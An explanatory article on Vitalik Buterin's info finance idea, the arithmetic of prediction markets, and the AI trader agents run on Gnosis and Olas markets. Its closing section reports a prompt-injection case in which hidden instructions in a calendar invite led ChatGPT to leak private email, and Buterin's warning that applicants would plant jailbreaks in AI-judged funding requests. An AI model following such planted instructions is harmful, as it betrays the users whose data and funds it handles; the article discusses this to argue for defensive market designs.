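# Vitalik Buterin's info finance proposal and the AI-agent markets of Gnosis and Olas

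## What did Buterin propose, and why did it depend on AI?

Info finance means designing a market so that its prices reveal a chosen piece of information. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain (a public ledger kept by many independent computers, on which programs can hold and pay out money), introduced the name in a November 2024 essay. It grew out of prediction markets, where people bet on future events and outsiders read the odds as a forecast. Economists have discussed such markets for decades. Buterin added the idea that AI agents, programs that can research a question and place a bet unaided, would make them work on questions too small to interest a human trader. Two groups of developers, Gnosis and Olas, already ran small markets of this kind.

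### From a bet to a probability

A prediction market sells contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens, and nothing if it does not. The University of Michigan's *Prediction Markets as “Truth Machines”* (2026) gives the example of a "Yes" contract on the Democrats winning the 2028 US presidential election. If it costs 60 cents, someone who thinks the chance is 70% will buy it, expecting to gain 10 cents per contract, while someone who thinks the chance is 50% will buy "No" at 40 cents instead. The price moves until nobody with money to trade sees a gain worth taking, and a price of 60 cents can then be read as a 60% chance. This estimate is rough, because opinions count in proportion to the money behind them and few people will tie up 97 cents for a year, without interest, to earn 3 cents.

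Two people can trade such contracts directly. Gnosis' *Automated Market Makers for Prediction Markets* gives the example of Alice, who thinks the chance of rain on Saturday is at least 80%, and Bob, who thinks it is at most 70%. Alice puts in $7.50 and Bob $2.50, and the system turns each dollar into one Yes token and one No token. They swap, leaving Alice with ten Yes tokens and Bob with ten No tokens, and an onlooker can infer a probability of about 75%. But Alice and Bob have to find each other first, which they probably won't do if the question is obscure.

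An automated market maker is a program that holds a stock of both tokens and always quotes a price, so traders don't need to find a counterparty. The simplest version, the constant-product market maker, keeps the number of Yes tokens times the number of No tokens constant after every trade. The price of Yes is the number of No tokens divided by the total number of tokens. If a sponsor deposits $10, the program starts with ten of each token, a product of 100 and a price of 50 cents. A trader then pays in $10 for Yes. The program turns the money into ten more of each token, giving it 20 of each, and hands over 15 Yes tokens to bring the product back to 100. It now holds 5 Yes and 20 No, so the price of Yes is 20/25, or 80 cents. Gnosis also offers an older design by the economist Robin Hanson, the logarithmic market scoring rule, under which the same $10 buys 15.85 tokens and moves the price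 to 75 cents.

Both designs are, mathematically, ways of paying people for forecasts. A scoring rule *S*(*p*, *y*) gives a forecaster a score for stating the probability *p* when the outcome is *y*. It is strictly proper if stating one's true belief earns the highest expected score. According to *An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets* (2023), any market maker that meets certain basic conditions is equivalent to such a rule. A trader who moves the price from *p*₁ to *p*₂ earns *S*(*p*₂, *y*) − *S*(*p*₁, *y*), so a trader with enough money does best by moving the price to the probability they believe. When many traders follow one another, the intermediate terms cancel, so the sponsor's total payout depends only on the opening price, the closing price and the outcome, not on the number of traders.

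### The November 2024 essay

Buterin's *From prediction markets to info finance* starts by observing that Polymarket, the largest prediction market built on a blockchain, is a betting site for the people who bet there and a news site for everyone else, who can read its charts. On the night of the 2024 US election, Polymarket put Donald Trump's chance above 95% while many commentators were still encouraging their audiences to expect good news for Kamala Harris. Buterin's preferred example is the Venezuelan election of July 2024. He had assumed that the protests against a rigged count would fail as usual, until he saw that people had staked more than $100,000 on a market giving a 23% chance that Nicolás Maduro would lose power. Maduro stayed in power, but Buterin had learned from the price that this attempt was serious and worth reading about. He does not advise trusting the charts outright,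 because if everyone did, anyone with money could manipulate them and nobody would dare to bet the other way.

Polymarket produces this information more or less as a by-product. Info finance makes it the purpose. The definition, as Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* reproduces it, has two steps: begin with a fact you want to know, then "deliberately design a market to optimally elicit that information from market participants". An ordinary prediction market is the plainest case. A decision market is more elaborate and is meant for choosing between two courses of action, A and B, by their effect on some measure M. It needs three bets:

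- which of the two decisions the organisation will take;
- the value of M if it takes A, with a payout of zero otherwise;
- the value of M if it takes B, with a payout of zero otherwise.

Dividing each contract's price by the probability of its option gives the expected value of M under that option. If the market gives A a 40% chance and the second and third contracts trade at 24 and 33, the expected value of M is 24/0.4, or 60, under A and 33/0.6, or 55, under B, so the traders favour A. But if managers would choose A only after hearing good news, M will look high under A because of the news rather than the decision. Demand is also a problem. The forecasting site Metaculus has asked related conditional questions, but according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026), the people who might have used the answers did not.

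Buterin's list of applications goes well beyond elections. Many blockchain projects are organisations run by token vote, whose members are asked to vote on more proposals than they want to read. A market could forecast how a vote would go, and members would hold real votes only occasionally (an instance of what he calls distilled human judgement). In science, markets could estimate which published findings would survive a repeat experiment, which researchers have already tried with apparent success. Funding for public goods, such as shared software, currently goes to projects that are good at publicity. Buterin would instead trace how much each project contributed to the ones built on it, and use a market-based judgement to set the weights. In advertising, the aim would be to predict whether a person will buy the product. He criticises personal tokens, which let people speculate on an individual's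 reputation, because the price measures something too vague and is prone to bubbles. He thinks they could become a tool for finding talent if what the token finally pays were better designed.

### Why small markets needed cheap traders

Nearly all of these uses involve what Buterin calls micro questions, which number in the millions and each have little at stake. He gives two reasons why human prediction markets tend to fail on them. First, no skilled analyst will study a question in detail for a few hundred dollars of profit. Second, traders can only win what other traders lose, and few people bet on a whim outside the large and sensational questions. Anyone who does trade on an obscure question may well know more than the analyst does. *I Championed Prediction Markets. Look What They’ve Become* (Platypus Economics, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which a White House teleprompter operator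 made about $100,000 on the betting platform Kalshi by wagering on what the president would say.

A sponsor can replace the missing naive traders by funding a market maker and accepting a loss. With human traders the loss must be large enough to pay for their time. An AI agent's time costs very little, so a small subsidy is enough. Buterin concludes that a market with only $10 of trading might give reasonably good information.

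He had made the argument more concretely in January 2024. Marginal Revolution's *Vitalik on AI and crypto* reprints a passage in which he proposes a $50 subsidy. At that amount, he writes, "humans will not care enough to bid", but thousands of AIs willing to work for less than $1 an hour would. The reward for any one answer might be tiny, but the same program can answer every question, so the reward for building one good forecaster could run into millions. He pointed to AIOmen, a Gnosis market with AI traders, as an early example, and listed other questions such markets might answer, including whether a social media post breaks the rules and whether an account is really Elon Musk's.

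Buterin gave no sums for this in either essay, so the following calculation is only an illustration. Take the constant-product market maker with its $10 of each token, a starting price of 0.5 and no fees, and a trader who knows that the true chance is 0.8. The trader should keep buying as long as the next share costs less than 80 cents, which means spending $10 on 15 shares, as in the example above. The shares pay out $12 on average, for an expected profit of $2. The sponsor is left with 5 Yes and 20 No tokens, worth 0.8 × $5 + 0.2 × $20 = $8 on average, and so expects to lose $2. With $50 of liquidity, the trader would spend $50 for an expected profit of $10. For liquidity *L* and a true chance *p*, the expected profit is *L* × (1 − 2√(*p*(1 − *p*))).

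| Sponsor's liquidity | Profit if true chance is 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0.20 | $2 | $4 |
| $50 | $1.01 | $10 | $20 |
| $1,000 | $20.20 | $200 | $400 |

Average pay in the US private sector was $38.10 an hour in November 2026, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which draws on official data. At that rate, $2 buys about three minutes of work and $10 about sixteen, and a good forecaster would charge more than the average. To cover one hour at the average rate, the sponsor would have to provide about $190 of liquidity if the true probability is 0.8, and nearly $1,900 if it is 0.6. An agent that costs $1 an hour, Buterin's figure, could spend almost two hours on the $10 market and still make a profit. If a single model query with a web search costs ten cents (an assumed price), even the 20-cent prize in the table would cover it, with ten cents left over.

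The core of the argument holds up as arithmetic, with two qualifications. First, the profit goes to a trader who knows the chance is 0.8. A trader who believes it is 0.8 when it is really 0.6 buys the same 15 shares and expects to lose $1. Cheap guesses earn nothing unless they improve on the opening price. Second, the image of thousands of AIs working on one question is misleading, because they have only $2 to share. At ten cents a query, that pays for about twenty queries. If a thousand agents each run one, they spend $100 to win $2. Buterin's answer, the reward for a forecaster that works everywhere, needs a very large number of markets. At $2 each, an agent would have to be first to the right price half a million times to earn $1 million, and sponsors would have to lose that amount.

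His premise that small markets work badly without AI is only partly right. Andrew Hall, a Stanford professor, reviews the evidence in Free Systems' *Building the truth machine*. Earlier research found accurate forecasts from markets with as few as 20 to 60 participants. Clinton and Huang studied more than 2,500 political contracts from the 2024 election and found that PredictIt, which capped positions at $850, got 93% of outcomes right, compared with 78% for Kalshi and 67% for Polymarket. After they controlled for the type of event, markets with more trading were not more accurate. Asterisk also reports no clear relationship between volume and accuracy in markets that run for less than 90 days, though volume did help in longer ones. The Asterisk article also describes small markets that failed badly. Kalshi's weekly COVID-19 questions averaged $8,000 of trading. A week before the Omicron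 variant arrived, one of them put the chance that German cases would pass 35,000 at 3%, and cases did pass that number.

Moving the price in a thin market takes little money. In the $10 example, $1.06 moves it from 50 to 55 cents. Anyone who moves the price further from the truth lets others profit by moving it back, so cheap agents could defend against this if at least one of them is watching and has a better estimate.

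### Who pays

The money that informed traders win has to come from someone else's losses. According to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Questions Current Incentives in Prediction Markets* (2026), Buterin named the only groups he expects to accept steady losses in a February 2026 post on X: naive traders, buyers of information, and hedgers, who lose a little on average in return for protection against a risk.

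Naive traders pay for most of the industry today. Roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume comes from sports betting, by Asterisk's count, and Capozzalo and Omelchenko (2026), in *Vitalik Calls Out Prediction Markets*, cite research in which about 70% of Polymarket traders lose money. Buterin, an investor in Polymarket, saw nothing morally wrong in taking money from people with "dumb opinions". But he called it "cursed" to rely on this too much, because a platform that profits from bad bets has a reason to encourage them (The Block, *Polymarket investor Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to 'dumb opinions'*, 2026). Info finance has a more basic problem in relying on such traders, because far fewer people have dumb opinions about a software project's next funding vote than about football.

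The buyers of information face a free-rider problem. Suppose a forecast is worth 50 cents to each of a hundred readers, and the market that produces it costs its sponsor $2. Together the readers gain $50, but no single reader has a reason to pay the $2, and all of them can read the price for free if someone else pays. A public market on an obscure question will therefore exist only where one sponsor values the answer at more than it costs to attract an informed trader. Cheap agents help a good deal. In the calculation above, they cut the necessary liquidity from about $190 to a few dollars, which makes many more questions worth funding for a single sponsor. The free-rider problem remains, but people have to be persuaded to pay only small sums. A company that keeps its market private avoids the problem altogether.

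Hall proposes a larger subsidy. He and Elliot Paschal collected the political contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket and estimated what it would cost to move each price by five cents. They found that a news outlet could safely report the prices of only 1.3% of the contracts, because the rest were too cheap to move. A Kalshi contract on whether New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, would raise corporate taxes had drawn less than $30,000. Kalshi's Super Bowl markets passed $1 billion, according to Blockworks' *Thursday links*. Hall would pay market makers to trade in the useful contracts, mainly with the platforms' sports revenue but also with money from philanthropists and government research agencies. He would also encourage AI agents to trade where humans will not.

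One objection is that a sponsor who wants an AI forecast can buy one directly. Five queries at ten cents each cost 50 cents, a quarter of the expected loss on the $10 market. Hall replies that agents can tell from prices which questions deserve attention, and that markets draw out private knowledge, such as a pollster's unpublished numbers, that no AI can find in public data. The second argument is stronger, but it applies only to large markets, because a pollster will not give away an unpublished result for $2, or even for $10. The first has a problem in newly opened markets. The program starts the price at 50 cents, so a gap between that price and an agent's estimate doesn't show whether anyone needs the answer. The size of the subsidy would be a better guide to that.

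By 2026, Buterin preferred prediction markets that serve hedgers. He imagined markets on regional price indices for housing, food, transport and other spending. An AI model on the user's device would study that person's expenses and assemble a matching basket of contracts. The basket would hold its value against the user's bills and could eventually replace stablecoins, the crypto tokens that track the dollar. Buterin had earlier complained that most prediction markets pay no interest, which makes them unattractive to hold for long. Some newer platforms do pay interest, and Alchemy's *Trueo* describes one where traders' deposits earn a return while the market is open. A commenter on Hall's post raised a harder objection, that a yes-or-no contract is clumsy insurance because it pays the same whether a tax rises a little or a lot. Buterin's plan would largely avoid this problem because its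 contracts would depend on the level of a price index.

Hedging also changes which questions get markets. A household has a stake in next year's rents and a shipping firm in the price of fuel, so markets on those could run without a sponsor. But nobody needs insurance against the answer to whether a particular account belongs to Elon Musk, or whether one psychology experiment will replicate. Buterin wanted AI traders for micro questions like these, and they still need someone willing to lose a few dollars on each.

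## How do the Gnosis and Olas agent markets work, and what have they shown?

Gnosis began in 2015 as a prediction market platform and later built general blockchain tools, including Safe, a wallet that follows programmed rules, and Gnosis Chain, a blockchain where a transaction costs a small fraction of a cent. Polymarket uses a Gnosis standard for turning possible outcomes into tokens, according to Gnosis' *The Rise of AI Agents in Prediction Markets* (2025). Gnosis also developed Omen, the market where the agents trade. A successor site, Presagio, opened in 2024 with a focus on AI forecasting. Olas started in 2021, under the name Autonolas, as a network for software agents that hold their own money and hire one another. A company called Valory builds most of it.

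The two groups began working together in 2023. Olas co-founder David Minarsch met Gnosis co-founder Martin Köppelmann at a gathering called Zuzalu, and they agreed that the cost of human participation was holding prediction markets back, as another Olas co-founder recounts in *The Prediction Agent Economy*. Human traders also tend to leave. Olas's (2024) case study of the project cites Polymarket data in which 49% of users were still active after one month and fewer than 1% after three.

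Buterin mentioned AIOmen, the AI-driven version of Omen, in his January 2024 essay, before he used the term info finance. He names neither Gnosis nor Olas in the November essay, so it is not evidence that he saw their markets as info finance in practice. Gnosis cited the January essay when it introduced Gnosis AI, a division that builds trading agents. By July 2025 Gnosis had also adopted the term info finance and wrote of "our original vision" of it, though it credited Buterin in the same post.

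### One question from start to finish

A typical question, taken from Gnosis, is whether Apple would launch the iPhone 16 by March 2, 2024. A market creator agent picks a subject from current events, writes the question, opens a market on Omen and supplies the liquidity. In Olas' *Coding Clairvoyance*, an early competition, agents could trade in 900 such markets, each with 10 xDAI of liquidity (xDAI is the currency of Gnosis Chain, worth about a dollar). Ten closed each day. The market makers could lose at most $9,000 in total, which is very little for 900 forecasts.

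The Olas co-founder admits that the market creators had no profit motive and were "more or less hardcoded". Info finance is supposed to start from a fact that somebody wants to know, but these questions came from the news, whether or not anybody wanted the answers.

A trader agent watches for new markets. It cannot forecast on its own, so it pays a mech, an agent that sells estimates. The mech runs an AI model over recent news and data and returns a probability with a confidence score. The trader tracks which mechs do well. Olas later added a shared ranking of the mechs' forecasting tools by accuracy and removed outdated ones, according to Olas' *Q3 2025* (2025).

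Suppose the mech estimates a 5% chance of an early iPhone. A No token is then worth 95 cents by that estimate, but the market opens at 50 cents. With $10 of liquidity and no trading fee, $1 buys 1.91 No tokens and raises the price of No to about 55 cents. If Apple doesn't launch the phone in time, the trader makes a profit of 91 cents. The next agent to spend $1 on No gets only 1.76 tokens. Once traders have spent a total of $33.59, the price of No reaches 95 cents, and anyone who accepts the mech's estimate can no longer expect to profit from trading.

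After the date passes, a closer agent pays a mech to find out what happened and uses the answer to close the market. If the event didn't happen, holders of No tokens then collect a dollar for each.

The Olas co-founder considers it a strong signal if 90% of the traders say yes. The signal is much weaker if they all bought the same estimate from the same mech, in which case a reader could skip the market and pay the mech directly. Scott Alexander considers a similar objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024). He imagines a search engine where a user pays 0.01 ETH, Ethereum's currency, to ask about the future, and several competing bots bet on the answer within seconds. He sees trust as the main advantage over a single AI forecaster, because the user doesn't have to rely on one company's claim that its model is the best. That advantage depends on real competition between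 the mechs.

The Olas co-founder had a similar product in mind, a service that would cheaply answer almost any question, such as whether hackers will break into a particular program or whether a customer will enjoy a particular film. The co-founder found current events rather dull but convenient for training the system.

### Gnosis's own traders

Gnosis AI built several trader agents with different strategies for answering yes-or-no questions, and published the code so that anyone could run or change them. One set of tools connects to the markets and another contains the agents. Gnosis also made a "social agent" that explains one trader's recent bets on Twitter and Farcaster.

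Gnosis' *Introducing the General Agent* describes the most ambitious of these programs. The developers wanted the agent to behave like a living organism on the blockchain, so it had to earn money or run out of funds for transaction fees. They gave it functions for checking its balance, buying and selling tokens, and collecting winnings. They then tried one set of instructions that explained how to trade and another that gave the agent only the goals of learning, surviving and evolving. The second set left it to work out the rest, including changes to its own instructions. Even with these vaguer goals, it placed a bet within ten steps.

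The agent's main expense was the AI model, at about $0.25 a run, which the developers left out of their discussion. That cost matters in a $10 market. Suppose an agent is right 65% of the time and bets $1 at the opening price. Its expected profit is 24 cents, less than the cost of running the model. The most profitable bet, about $3.63, would make 46 cents on average and leave 21 cents after the model cost, but only for the first agent to bet.

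### Accuracy

The 65% in that example is Gnosis's own figure for its best agents, from the post introducing Gnosis AI, apparently in 2024. Olas reported 79% accuracy in November 2024. A year later, Olas' *Q4 2025* (2025) gave "up to ~74%" for selected agents. In March 2026 Minarsch said that prompting an ordinary model alone usually does no better than a coin flip, while models inside purpose-built tools had reached "up to 70% and higher", according to BitcoinEthereumNews' *AI agents are quietly rewriting prediction market trading*, a reprint of a CoinDesk article.

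The 2024 and 2025 figures probably cover different questions and periods, since it would be odd for the best agents of 2025 to do worse than the whole group did in 2024. If so, comparing them doesn't show whether the agents got better or worse.

A bigger problem is that accuracy depends on how many of the questions end in No. News-based questions with a deadline a few days or weeks away tend to end in No, because most things don't happen on a given schedule. If 79 out of 100 questions end in No, a program that always answers No is right 79% of the time without doing any forecasting. It would also make money, because No is far too cheap in a market that opens at 50 cents. A trader who buys the most profitable amount of No in a $10 market would earn $1.85 on average. So traders could profit on Omen simply because the creators opened their markets at the wrong price. Olas and Gnosis would need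 to publish the always-No score beside their own to rule this out.

Calibration matters just as much, because a trader uses the stated probability to decide how much to buy. The agent in the table below picks the right side 79% of the time, and only its stated confidence varies. In each case it is the first trader in a $10 market, pays no fees and buys until the price matches its estimate.

| Probability the agent gives its side | Amount it spends | Average result |
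|---|---|---|
| 60% | $2.25 | +$0.98 |
| 79% | $9.40 | +$1.85 |
| 90% | $20.00 | +$1.07 |
| 95% | $33.59 | −$0.97 |
| 99% | $89.50 | −$11.69 |

All five agents have the same accuracy. Capping the size of each bet would limit the last two agents' losses from overconfidence, but their probabilities would still mislead a reader who took them at face value.

An accurate agent can also lose money if the price is too high when it bets. One that is right 79% of the time but bets late, at 85 cents a share, loses 6 cents per share on average. Whether an agent can beat the market price is the most important test for info finance, because an agent that only agrees with a price others have already moved adds no information, however often it is right.

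Luck inflates the figures for the top agents. If 300 agents each made 100 bets by tossing a coin, the best would probably get about 64% right, or about 70% if each made only 50 bets. Gnosis had far fewer than 300 agents of its own, so luck may explain less of its 65%, but neither group states how many bets its leading agents placed.

Olas's website avoids some of this by averaging accuracy over the last 10,000 trades, but many of those trades may concern the same event. If 300 agents each bet once on ten new questions a day, 10,000 trades cover only about 33 questions. A few surprising news stories could move the average a good deal.

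Minarsch's figure of 70% and higher has another possible weakness, since he doesn't specify whether it comes from live bets or a benchmark. If it comes from a benchmark of past questions, the answers may have been in the model's training data, which isn't a problem with live bets.

### Transactions

The growth in activity is easier to establish. The Olas co-founder counted over 300,000 transactions by the agents in early 2024. By that November, Olas reported more than 340,000 a month, from over 300 agents a day, and put the agents' share of all Safe transactions on Gnosis Chain at over 35%. Köppelmann, quoted on the same page, calls it the majority. In July 2025, Gnosis reported 361 daily agents and a total of 8.2 million transactions. According to Olas' *Prediction Trader is Now Omenstrat* (2026), the total had passed 13 million by January 2026.

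A transaction represents much less than a forecast. Creating a market, paying a mech, placing a bet, closing a market and registering an agent each take a transaction. The November 2024 figures work out at roughly 38 transactions per active agent per day. Olas classes 10 million of the 13 million transactions as dealings between agents, mainly purchases of predictions and other services from mechs, which leaves at most about 3 million for bets and everything else. Even a correct count of the bets would not show how much money was staked.

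Between July 2025 and January 2026 the agents made about 760,000 transactions a month, more than twice the rate of November 2024. But the number of daily agents had risen only from a little over 300 in November 2024 to 361 in July 2025.

### The move to Polymarket

In January 2026 Olas renamed its original trader agent Omenstrat. Over the previous year it had upgraded the agent with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and a filter for choosing markets. In February it launched a second agent, Polystrat, which trades on Polymarket. Users deposit money and either accept the default strategy, which Olas labels "risky", or describe their own in plain language, according to Olas' *Introducing Polystrat, an AI Agent That Trades Polymarket on Autopilot* (2026). The agent then trades around the clock from the user's computer. By early April, Polystrat agents had made nearly 14,700 trades in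 1,750 markets, according to Olas' *Q1 2026* (2026).

Polymarket should be a harder test than Omen because the agents trade against humans with real money at stake. After about a month, Minarsch reported that over 37% of Polystrat agents were in profit, compared with less than half that share of humans. The same article puts the share of humans who make money at 7% to 13%. But Capozzalo and Omelchenko cite research in which about 70% of Polymarket traders lost money, so up to 30% may have made a profit, which would make Polystrat's lead small.

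The two groups may not be comparable. An agent that has traded for a month has had less time to lose its early winnings than a person who has traded for years. Many of the "humans" may also be programs, since by one estimate in the article more than 30% of Polymarket wallets use AI agents. The share of agents in profit also leaves out the size of the gains and losses. If 37 agents make $10 each and 63 lose $10 each, the group is down $260.

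Valory also reported a 376% return on the best single trade. Any winning share bought for 21 cents gives that return, and shares at that price should win about one time in five.

Polystrat is further from Buterin's proposal than Omenstrat. It trades in markets that have already attracted human money, whereas Buterin wanted AI traders for questions that humans ignore. Minarsch still expects agents to be most useful in this "long tail" of small markets. Good results on Polymarket would support part of that argument by showing that the agents can forecast, but they wouldn't show that anyone will pay for the small markets.

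### Token rewards

Operators can also earn rewards in OLAS, the network's token, for running a trader agent, even if its bets aren't profitable. To qualify, an operator must deposit enough OLAS, and the agent must perform a required activity every day. Only trader agents were eligible when the Olas co-founder described the scheme in 2024. The co-founder called the rewards especially useful "before the agents have matured to be reliably profitable".

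The daily activity reward is a different kind of subsidy from the money in a market maker. On average, a trader can take the market maker's money only by moving the price closer to the truth. An agent gets the same activity reward even if its bets are worthless, so an operator who cares only about the reward should make the smallest bets that qualify. Paid activity can still help the market a little, because agents that bet badly to earn the reward lose money to better forecasters, much as naive human traders do. The agents' OLAS rewards cover these losses.

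Token rewards make the published returns hard to interpret. An agent's "Total ROI" includes both betting profits and token rewards, after subtracting bets, transaction fees and payments to mechs, according to Olas' *Data verification*. An agent that bets $100, gets back $90, pays $5 in fees and receives $25 of OLAS would show a gain of $10, even though it lost $15 on its bets and fees.

The number of active agents has the same weakness. Olas counts an agent as active on any day it makes at least one transaction. Since rewards require daily activity, hundreds of agents may be active only because the rewards are worth collecting. Their activity shows that the software works and that agents can buy services from each other for tiny sums, which was not obvious in 2023, but it doesn't show that anybody reads the forecasts.

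Olas reduced the maximum number of new tokens it can issue over the next ten years, according to Olas' *Q2 2025* (2025), and transactions kept rising. This was not a clean test of whether agents would stay if rewards were cut, because a lower maximum does not necessarily mean lower payments to operators.

The early competition based rewards on results instead. Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, offered about $5,000 in its own tokens to the three agents with the highest profits over two weeks. About 150 markets closed in that time, with a total of $1,500 in liquidity, so the prizes were worth more than the most the market makers could lose. This made it attractive to cheat by opening a second account and losing money to the first, which would cost almost nothing. Kleros reserved the right to exclude anyone who tried. Gnosis has also promoted Infinite Games, a separate project that pays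 AI forecasters using proper scoring rules.

### Late 2026

In spring 2026, within a few months of Olas's expansion to Polymarket, Polymarket changed its wallet design. The new wallets don't work with Pearl, the app through which people run Olas agents. New users could not join Polystrat unless Valory fundamentally rewrote the code, according to Olas's *A short update on Pearl*. Valory also stopped updating two agents outside prediction markets, Optimus and Agents.fun, because few people were using them. It had already retired the original mechs in the first quarter and moved their business to an open marketplace.

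In August, Olas released a test version of Pearl Connect, which gives Anthropic's Claude coding tools a crypto wallet. *Olas launches Pearl Connect for Claude coding agents* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that a user can research a market, buy an estimate from a specialised agent and prepare a trade in one session. If people buy estimates this way without a token reward, that would be better evidence of demand than any of the transaction counts. Gnosis AI's current activity is less clear. Gnosis still presented Presagio and its own agents as live in July 2025, but the later totals for Omen come from Olas and cover Olas's agents.

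Nobody outside the two projects appears to have published a study of the agents' calibration. Valory's *Traders monitoring dashboard* gives weekly medians and quartiles for all traders, not just results for the best performers, but it is not independent. An outsider could study calibration, because the bets and their outcomes are on a public blockchain. They would collect the probabilities that the mechs sold, group them into bands, and compare each band with how often the events happened. The market price just before each bet would be the baseline for judging the mechs' forecasts. The 900 markets of the early competition would have been enough for a rough answer. If 90 of the questions fell in the band around 80%, the true rate would be known to within about eight percentage points.

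## Can AI agents and markets stand in for human judges?

Olas's closer agents settle markets on plain facts, such as whether Apple launched a phone. It takes judgement to decide whether a social media post is a scam or how much funding a piece of software deserves, and people have to accept the verdict. Buterin has made two proposals for reaching such verdicts with little human work. In January 2024 he suggested that AIs settle most disputes among themselves, with humans as a last resort. In November 2024 he suggested that traders, many of them AIs, forecast what a trusted human process would decide, an idea he credits to Robin Hanson. Both proposals keep humans out of nearly every case, but they give traders very different reasons to be honest.

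### Dispute rounds

The January passage, which Marginal Revolution reprints, refers to dispute systems like those of Kleros and Augur, an early prediction market on Ethereum. AIs would take part in the early rounds, and humans would step in only after both sides had committed large sums. Buterin doesn't give exact rules, but a reader's reply to his older forum post, *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs*, sketches some that would suit this design.

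Suppose a post promises to double any cryptocurrency sent to a certain address, and a user reports it. An AI agent deposits $1 on "remove". If nobody objects, the platform removes the post. An agent that disagrees can deposit $2 on "keep", someone on the first side can answer with $4, and so on. When one side gives up, the other takes its money. If a deposit passes $1,000, a human judge decides the case for a fee of $100.

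A dispute reaches the judge after eleven deposits, which total $1,365 from one side and $682 from the other. Few disputes over a single post will get that far, but the judge still influences the rest, because an agent that expects to lose in front of a human has no reason to deposit more. The obvious weakness is that if an AI removes someone's honest post, that person might need hundreds of dollars to get a human to look at it. Other people's agents could put up the money in return for the losing side's deposits, if they are confident about how the judge would rule.

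Clear-cut cases have the opposite problem. An agent that correctly reports obvious spam wins nothing if nobody takes the other side of the bet. A developer who tried a related system on the Reddit forum r/ethtrader expected this to be the main difficulty, since whoever reports the spam still pays a transaction fee.

### Distilled judgement

Now suppose the platform has a panel of moderators whom its users trust, but each ruling takes two days and costs $50. When the same post appears, the platform opens a market on whether the panel would remove it and adds a small subsidy. Agents read the post and trade. If "remove" reaches 90 cents within a minute, the platform hides the post.

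In Buterin's illustration, the panel rules on only 0.01% of the posts, which the platform picks at random, by trading volume or by a mix of the two. The ruling determines who wins the bets. Prices should come to approximate the panel's judgement, because only traders who predict it well make money. Buterin calls this "distilled human judgement", after the practice of training a small AI model to imitate a large one.

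The price is a forecast of the panel's opinion, so if the panel has odd tastes, agents profit by copying those tastes. In a forum post describing an earlier version of the idea, Buterin therefore limited it to obvious spam, scams and other malicious posts. On more subjective matters, he wanted platforms to ask for the community's own opinion rather than its guess about a moderator's opinion. Token votes and public funding, two of the uses in his November essay, go well beyond that limit.

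The forum post also warns that a moderator could bet in markets they are about to settle. Buterin would replace the moderator with a large group that votes publicly. Such a group is slow, but that matters little if it rarely has to vote.

### What an unchecked bet is worth

Buterin lists three ways to treat the bets in markets that the panel never checks. The platform could refund everyone, pay no one, or treat the side that the average price favours as the winner. He gives no figures, so those below are illustrative calculations.

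Start with refunds. In the $10 market described earlier, a trader who correctly moves the price from 50 to 80 cents expects to make $2. If the panel checks only 0.01% of the markets, the same bet is worth $0.0002, and a ten-cent model query costs 500 times as much. The platform can fix this by checking more posts or by raising the payouts on the ones it checks. For a million posts, with the panel at $50 a ruling, the choices look like this:

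| Share checked | Payouts | Cost of the panel | Traders' expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | normal | $50 million | $2 million |
| 0.01% | normal | $5,000 | $200 |
| 5% | normal | $2.5 million | $100,000 |
| 0.01% | 500 times normal | $5,000 | $100,000 |

One query per post costs $100,000 in total, which either of the last two rows would just cover. Raising the payouts is much the cheaper of the two, but with 500 times the liquidity, a trader would have to stake $5,000 on every post, or $5 billion in total, almost all of which would be refunded.

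In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta describe a design for dividing grants that largely avoids this. Applied to the posts, one dollar would buy a ticket in each of the million markets. If the panel checks 100 of them, those 100 tickets pay a cent each and the others become worthless. Traders bet with the tickets, so they can use the same dollar in every market at once, and $500,000 is enough where $5 billion would otherwise be needed. Tickets also make it workable to pay nothing in unchecked markets. In ordinary dollars, nobody would pay 80 cents for a share that is worthless 99.99% of the time. A price of 0.8 tickets still means an 80% chance, because the ticket and the share both become worthless if the market isn't checked. The traders must not know in advance which markets the panel will check.

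Letting the price decide is more dangerous. Suppose the agents have correctly priced "remove" at 80 cents and "keep" at 20. In a $10 market, the scammer can buy 15 "keep" shares for $5, which raises their price to 50 cents. Spending one more cent pushes "keep" above "remove". If the closing price decides, the shares pay $15 unless the panel happens to check the post, so the scammer makes about $10 and the scam stays up.

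Buterin's use of the average price would stop such a last-second trade, but traders would still earn nearly all their money by predicting each other. Suppose an agent is 95% sure the panel would remove the post but certain that the other traders will settle on "keep". A "remove" share is worth about a hundredth of a cent to it, so it should bet on "keep". Honest forecasting is also profitable if traders expect it from each other, and such a market might work well for a long time. But once the traders settle on a shared mistake, each has little reason to bet against it.

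One developer who replied to the forum post built a prototype that combines the two proposals. The outcome with the higher price becomes the provisional result, and anyone can challenge it by staking money. Each further challenge requires twice the stake of the last, and after a set number of challenges the moderator decides. This lets traders who spot a wrong price force a human ruling instead of hoping for a random check.

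### Why not let a model decide?

The cheapest arrangement would be for the platform to follow a single AI model's judgments. Buterin's January 2024 essay describes this as using AI as "the rules of the game" rather than as a player, and Blockworks' *It’s Vitalik’s birthday today — and he’s optimistic on crypto-AI integrations* reports that he gave this use more attention than any other. If the model is public, a scammer can run a private copy, reword the post thousands of times and publish a version that passes. Keeping the model secret makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, because the scammer can still see which posts survive. Secrecy also stops users from checking whether the operator has biased the model, so they have to trust a central authority again.

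In September 2025 Eito Miyamura, who runs the AI company EdisonWatch, showed how to make ChatGPT leak private email. The attacker sends a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions, and ChatGPT follows them when the user asks for help preparing for the day. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”* reports that Buterin responded that if an AI handed out funding, applicants would put a jailbreak (text that makes a model ignore its rules) and "gimme all the money" wherever they could. He preferred an open market where anyone can contribute a model and anyone can trigger a spot check by a human jury aided by language models.

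The November essay describes the same division of labour, with the market as the engine and a trusted process outside it as the steering wheel. An applicant who fools one model no longer gets the money automatically, because other models can bet against the fooled model and win when the jury rules. This protection is weaker if the models make the same mistakes. Jurors may also be misled if they read a language model's summary of the application, since the hidden instructions can influence the summary.

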